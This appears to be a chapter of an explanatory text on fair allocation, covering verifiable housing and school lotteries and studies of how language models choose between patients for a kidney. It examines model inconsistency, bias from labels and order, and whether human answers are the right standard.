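| Publish the final list of application numbers before the draw | Add a friend once the seed is known, under a number that wins |
| Publish the exact program before the draw | Use a program that picks chosen people |
| Announce in advance which later public event will supply the seed | Try many seeds in private and use a convenient one |
| Publish the seed and results so that anyone can rerun the draw | Announce winners the program did not choose |

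The seed could, for example, come from the national lottery numbers drawn two days after applications close. If the city wants to keep the list or program private until after the draw, it can first publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. When the city later releases the file, anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint.

The source of the seed matters even if the program works correctly. Suppose an insider in a draw the size of Wuhan's could secretly choose any six-digit seed. Of the million possible seeds, about 14 would make three particular friends all win, and a computer could find them quickly. Probably no seed would work for four friends. To help 73 clients, the insider would have to change the program or the results.

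Beijing's first draw for car licence plates, in January 2011, followed part of this approach. According to Zhengzhou Evening News' *北京首次机动车摇号结束* (2011), officials drew balls to pick six people from a group of applicants' representatives and members of the city's political bodies. One was absent, so a member of staff took his place. Each of the six used a computer to pick a random digit, giving the seed 040815. Staff opened a sealed disc with the details of more than 180,000 applicants only after the seed was set, and the program then selected 17,600 of them. Sealing the list first meant nobody could adjust it to suit the seed. But a seed from an outside event would have removed the need to trust the computer that produced the digits.

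Beijing also publishes seeds for housing draws. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area's *北京市共有产权住房摇号结果公示* (2024) gives the seed 352118 alongside the order in which 97 families could choose their homes. A reader would also need the program and the original list to check that order.

### What parents worked out in New York

Families can find out a lot about a lottery even when the authorities explain little. Parents in New York, working with Rutgers University computer scientist Amélie Marian, pieced together how the city used random numbers to assign school places, as Marian describes in *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability through Crowdsourcing* (2023).

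New York matches children to schools by deferred acceptance, the procedure used in Boston, and gives each child one random number for all schools. These numbers became much more important in 2021, when the pandemic had disrupted grades and tests. The education department refused to disclose them, telling parents that families could not understand such long strings of digits and letters. It released the numbers after parents organised a campaign of requests under the state's freedom of information law.

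The strings had 32 characters, each a digit from 0 to 9 or a letter from a to f. Marian compared numbers with results and established that the department sorted them by their characters from left to right, with 0 best and f worst. A family could therefore estimate its place in the order from the first two characters. A number starting with 3a, for instance, was better than about 77% of the others.

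Marian next asked families to submit those two characters anonymously, along with the school their child got and any schools they had ranked higher. She used the worst number among children admitted to each school and the best number among those turned away to find a range for its cut-off. The high-school survey drew 136 responses in 2021 and 647 by May 2023.

The answers revealed things that the department had not told applicants. Beacon High School, one of the most popular, asked for essays, but even a child with a perfect essay score needed a lottery number starting with 6 or lower, which excluded more than half of applicants. Another school gave full marks to everyone who submitted an essay, so the lottery number decided who got in.

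Parents also discovered that the department had broken its promise to issue new random numbers for each waiting list. In July 2022 it confirmed that some schools had kept the old ones. Children with bad numbers were therefore disadvantaged again on the waiting lists, while children who already had good places received further offers. The same year, parents found that they could cancel an application, start again and get a new number. A family that drew three numbers and kept the best would have had a 58% chance of a number in the top quarter, instead of 25%. The department denied that there was a "glitch" but said it would fix it.

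The survey could not establish whether the numbers were fair. Some parents suspected that the department favoured certain schools or groups, often because they knew several children with bad numbers. Marian points out that small groups often have unusual luck. Publishing every number would let parents check whether the numbers were evenly spread, but it would not expose an official who swapped two children's numbers, because the overall spread would stay the same. To rule out a swap, parents would need to be able to rerun the draw.

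The families who took part were also unrepresentative. In 2023, 9% had low incomes, compared with about 72% of all applicants. The survey covered only about a quarter of the high schools. Marian warns that the results probably help privileged families most unless the department does more to inform everyone else. The department now shows applicants their numbers, but when Marian wrote, it still did not publish the cut-offs.

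### People who should not have been on the list

If Wuhan had published its list, program and seed, anyone could have rerun the draw and found that an unrigged program would have chosen different winners. But a rerun would not have revealed the false certificates. If the organisers had only helped ineligible people to enter, and had left the computer alone, every rerun would have produced the announced winners. If 1,000 of the 5,141 entrants had been ineligible, they would have won about 24 of the 124 homes.

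Finding such entrants requires more information about applicants than their application numbers. In Shenzhen, the authorities published the names of people approved to buy affordable homes, and at least 299 were city workers whom the government had described as impoverished part-timers. Some lived in luxury complexes, according to Shanghai Daily's *Cheap homes scandal rocks Shenzhen*. Publishing names helped expose these buyers, but it also reveals honest applicants' poverty to their neighbours.

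A city can avoid much of that exposure by checking the winners privately against tax and property records before they buy. In Wuhan this would have meant checking 124 families rather than 5,141. If a winner was ineligible, the home could go to the next family in the random order, and the draw would remain fair to everyone else. Someone independent of the offices that certified the applicants would have to do the checks, since officials in Wuhan had helped forge the papers.

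## Language models asked to choose who gets a kidney

Unlike a verifiable housing lottery or the US kidney formula, a language model has no published rule for choosing between people. Developers train it on huge amounts of text and adjust it with examples and feedback, but nobody sets a policy on how much a patient's age or drinking should count. A hospital that asked a model to pick a recipient would have to infer from the model's choices how much each factor counted.

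### Working out the weights from the choices

Researchers usually describe two patients, ask which one should get the only available kidney, and repeat this with many pairs. Pairs that differ in one attribute show which way it counts. Pairs in which attributes conflict show how much each counts against the others. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, estimated weights from people's choices with a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

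ln(chance of choosing A ÷ chance of choosing B) = the sum, over all attributes, of weight × (A's value − B's value)

Suppose two patients are alike except that one has waited a year longer, and the chooser picks that patient 60% of the time. The weight of a year's waiting is then ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. If the chooser picks a patient with one extra expected year of life 55% of the time, the weight of that year is 0.201. Waiting therefore counts about double, as it did in one version of the earlier formula for patients A, B and C. A had waited six years longer than C, but C would gain eight more years of life than A. A's score is higher by 6 × 0.405 − 8 × 0.201 = 0.82, so we would expect the chooser to pick A about 70% of the time.

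If the chooser picks the longer-waiting patient every time, the method can show that waiting counts in a patient's favour, but not how much. The formula also assumes a single set of weights, which may not describe a language model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) used forced choices between every pair of items in several collections, including 50 people whom an autonomous car might have to sacrifice. Several hidden rankings predicted the models' choices better than one did.

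### Different models, different patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on dilemmas that earlier researchers had given to people. The first set had 14 pairs of patients who differed in at least one of age, alcohol consumption and number of dependents. When only age or drinking differed, the models mostly agreed with the human majority and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They agreed with the majority less about dependents. Most people favoured the patient with more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the one with fewer.

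The models differed more from one another when attributes conflicted. In a second test, 289 people compared eight patients, and each model did so 30 times. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and were healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which three of the models chose each patient. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the patients in the same order as people did.

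| Patient | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 83 | 81 | 85 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 60 | 72 | 43 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 58 | 47 | 68 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 42 | 53 | 34 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 41 | 31 | 51 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 16 | 16 | 11 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 1 | 0 | 7 |

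DeepSeek-R1 consistently chose the younger patient, regardless of the other facts, and Llama 3.3 consistently chose the lighter drinker. People generally put age first too, but they made exceptions, ranking a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer below a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank. A hospital using DeepSeek-R1 would have given the kidney to the 30-year-old, and one using Llama 3.3 to the 70-year-old, though neither hospital had adopted a policy on drinking. The official US ranking gives no points for drinking habits or dependents.

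Dickerson and colleagues also used harder pairs, on which people were divided. The models gave relatively more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours she could work afterwards, and relatively less to waiting time and obesity.

### Irrelevant details that changed the answer

Some of these priorities depended on how the researchers asked. GPT-4o put drinking ahead of age when it answered all the questions in one conversation, but put age strictly first when each question came in a new conversation. Swapping the order of the two patients' descriptions changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's choice in 5 of the 14 pairs but never changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

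Asked in fresh conversations to choose between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in the same state of health, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose whichever was labelled "Patient A", regardless of age or drinking. No purpose of allocation could justify giving weight to a label. Doing so also makes favouritism easy, since a clerk who had noticed the pattern could help a friend by entering her as Patient A, without falsifying any facts.

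*Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro on real records from the US transplant network instead of invented patients. The models first had to judge whether a kidney suited a patient, using three criteria: compatible blood types, heights within 12.5 cm and weights within 15 kg. With the criteria stated in the prompt, they were right 80 to 88% of the time. Claude wrongly rejected half of the suitable pairs. An ordinary program would apply these criteria without error.

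The researchers then took 20 kidneys, each with 15 suitable patients, and had the models either choose one patient or rank all 15. They scored the rankings with the Borda method from voting theory, which here gives 14 points for first place, 13 for second, and so on down to 0. When the records left out blood type, height and weight, GPT-4o and Claude chose women more often than their share of the patients would predict, while Gemini chose men more often. With the full records, all three models' results were closer to proportional.

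This is weak evidence of bias for or against either sex. Each model saw the same 20 groups many times, so a few women with strong claims could have produced much of the pattern. A more direct test would change only the recorded sex and see whether the model still chose the same patient. The form of the question did affect the results. Leaving out the medical facts put more Black patients near the top of Gemini's full rankings, but made Gemini pick Black patients less often when it had to choose just one person.

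Pairwise choices can also contradict one another. A model may choose patient 1 over 2, 2 over 3, and 3 over 1, so no ranking fits all three answers. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) counted such circles when versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek compared pairs of homeless households or pairs of emergency patients from real datasets. Their score is 1 minus the ratio of circles found to the maximum possible. Five patients form ten groups of three, of which at most five can be circles, so a single circle gives a score of 0.8. A patient's place in the ranking depends more on how the software happens to resolve the circles when there are more of them.

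Pokharel and colleagues also measured how similar a model's rankings were from one run to the next. Llama's choices contained the fewest circles, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable. A hospital that checked only one of these properties might pick the wrong model. Neither check would detect a model that consistently put the same group last.

### When the claims are about equal

People sometimes think that two patients have equally good claims. Dickerson and colleagues repeated their first set of pairs with a third option, "Flip a coin". People chose it fairly regularly across the pairs, but the models hardly ever did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, though still much less often than people did. Rewording the option, for example as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", made little difference overall.

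This matters for impartiality because a slight preference can exclude a group completely. Suppose 100 hospitals each have one kidney and two patients with about equal claims to it, one with a child and one without. Tossing coins would give about 50 of the kidneys to patients without children. If all the hospitals used a model that always chose the parent, patients without children would get none.

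A point formula can be just as decisive, since a lead of a hundredth of a point still puts a patient first. But a language model's choice may depend on something nobody intended to count.

Without the coin option, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority, compared with only 0.2 to 6.2% of each model's answers. The comparison can be read as measuring each model's answers against either its own majority choice or people's.

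The models' figures are consistent with departures from their own usual answers. The human figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it combines many people who disagree with one another, and a single consistent person would also give the same answer nearly every time. The models rarely chose to flip a coin, which is better evidence because it shows how seldom they treated two claims as equal even when they could.

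Newer models left the choice to chance far more often in a different kind of case. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, eight of them released in 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Seven ran both with and without extended reasoning, making 19 versions. In its cases, Patient B had smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs, which can contribute to kidney failure, and Patient A had not. B had since stopped, and a doctor expected both patients to do equally well after a transplant.

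In an earlier study with human participants, 67.6% gave the kidney to A, 3.2% gave it to B, and the rest left it to chance. The models chose "Decide Randomly" in 82.6% of trials. This fell to 64% when each question came in a separate conversation, so earlier questions in the same conversation had probably encouraged random choices. The wording of the option mattered less. Five of the models were tested with different labels, and they chose "decide randomly" in 79% of answers and "flip a coin" in 74%.

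In a related scenario, the models rated B's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 out of 5, almost the same as people did (4.42), but they rated deciding on that basis as more unfair (5.6 out of 7, against 3.9 for people). They also rated B much less responsible for the kidney failure if B could not easily have known the risk (2.1 out of 7, against 5.1 if B knew), while people's ratings hardly changed.

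Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier coin-flip results to the patients being compared. The patients in Dickerson's study differed in ways that many people consider relevant, such as age, whereas those in Hosseini's differed only in past behaviour. This is plausible, but Llama 3.3 is the only model in both studies, so some of the change may come from how developers trained the newer models.

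If allocation is meant to help people who need a kidney and will benefit from it, a random choice between A and B is impartial. Someone who thinks people should bear the consequences of their own choices would disagree. Both views rest on a value judgment, which a hospital could make by accident when choosing its software. GPT-5.4 mini picked B in about a fifth of trials, while Llama 4 Scout almost always picked A and never left the decision to chance.

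### Whether people's answers are the right standard

These studies mostly judge models by how closely their choices match people's, and further training can improve the match. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 30 choices from each of 132 people, then tested them on each person's next ten. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 58% of the choices correctly before this training and 77% after. When people could also choose to flip a coin, its accuracy rose from 45% to 66%.

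The training taught the models to flip coins, but not when people would flip them. More than 60% of the models' flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they failed to flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives less reason for optimism about such training. It studied fairness judgements about dividing scarce goods more generally, and found models hard to align with people using existing datasets.

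A decision tree, a much simpler program that sorts cases by a short series of yes-or-no questions, did about as well as the trained language models. It predicted 78% of the choices without the coin option and 64% with it. A hospital that wanted to imitate these 132 people could therefore use a rule that patients could read, and lose almost no accuracy.

No program could have predicted every choice, because people sometimes answer the same dilemma differently. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had repeatedly shown people some of the same kidney dilemmas to test whether their answers were stable. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues did this on a larger scale: 404 people each completed three to five sessions, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, and more often for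 pairs with more conflicting attributes.

A program that always predicted each person's usual answer would thus have been right only 80 to 94% of the time on those six pairs. Dickerson's pairs were different, but some of the errors there probably also arose because people's answers varied.

It is also unclear which of a person's answers a model should learn. Some participants seem to have considered fewer attributes over time, while others' answers varied in ways that could come from tiredness or inattention. Someone who changes her mind after reflection may give a better answer the second time, but a list of choices does not show why her answer changed.

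Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation. The participants split 14 to 6 and 12 to 8 on two pairs of patients that everyone saw. Four changed their opinions during the discussion, and six were unsure of some of their decisions.

Even people who considered the same attribute used it differently. Some cared only whether a patient had any dependents, others gave priority to those with young children, and a few thought counting dependents at all was unfair to people without children. Some considered waiting time only once it approached five years, because interviewers had told them that dialysis patients live five to ten years on average. A formula that adds a fixed amount for each dependent or year of waiting would misrepresent how these people decided, even if it predicted most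 of their choices.

Comparing a model's choices with people's is a reasonable test when one patient has the better claim on almost every count. More than 90% of people typically agree about such pairs, and choosing the other patient would require a very good explanation. The models Dickerson and colleagues tested passed this test. In contested cases, matching the majority shows only that a model's choices are popular, which does not make them impartial. Most people in the smoking and drinking study would have put B behind A, but this does not show that the purpose of a transplant programme justifies doing so.

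### From hypothetical patients to real ones

All these choices were hypothetical, including those based on real records. Murray and colleagues report that the Duke Institute for Health Innovation announced in 2024 that it was working on using language models and other generative AI in organ allocation. The announcement shows interest in using these models, but it doesn't show that one has decided who gets an organ.

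Language models could affect allocation without ranking anyone. Hosseini and colleagues note that these models already help with clinical notes, diagnosis and treatment recommendations. If a clinic relied on a model's summary to decide whom to refer for a transplant, a patient whose summary left out something important might never reach the waiting list, like patient D in the earlier example.

Thirteen of the 20 interviewees thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted hospitals to use it cautiously and with much human oversight. But a doctor who sees a single confident recommendation has little to oversee. Dickerson and colleagues suggest showing how often a model gives each plausible answer, and rechecking its choices whenever the prompt or the model changes. A hospital could also run every comparison twice, swapping the order of the patients. If the recommendation changed,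 the doctor would know it had depended on the order and not on the patients.
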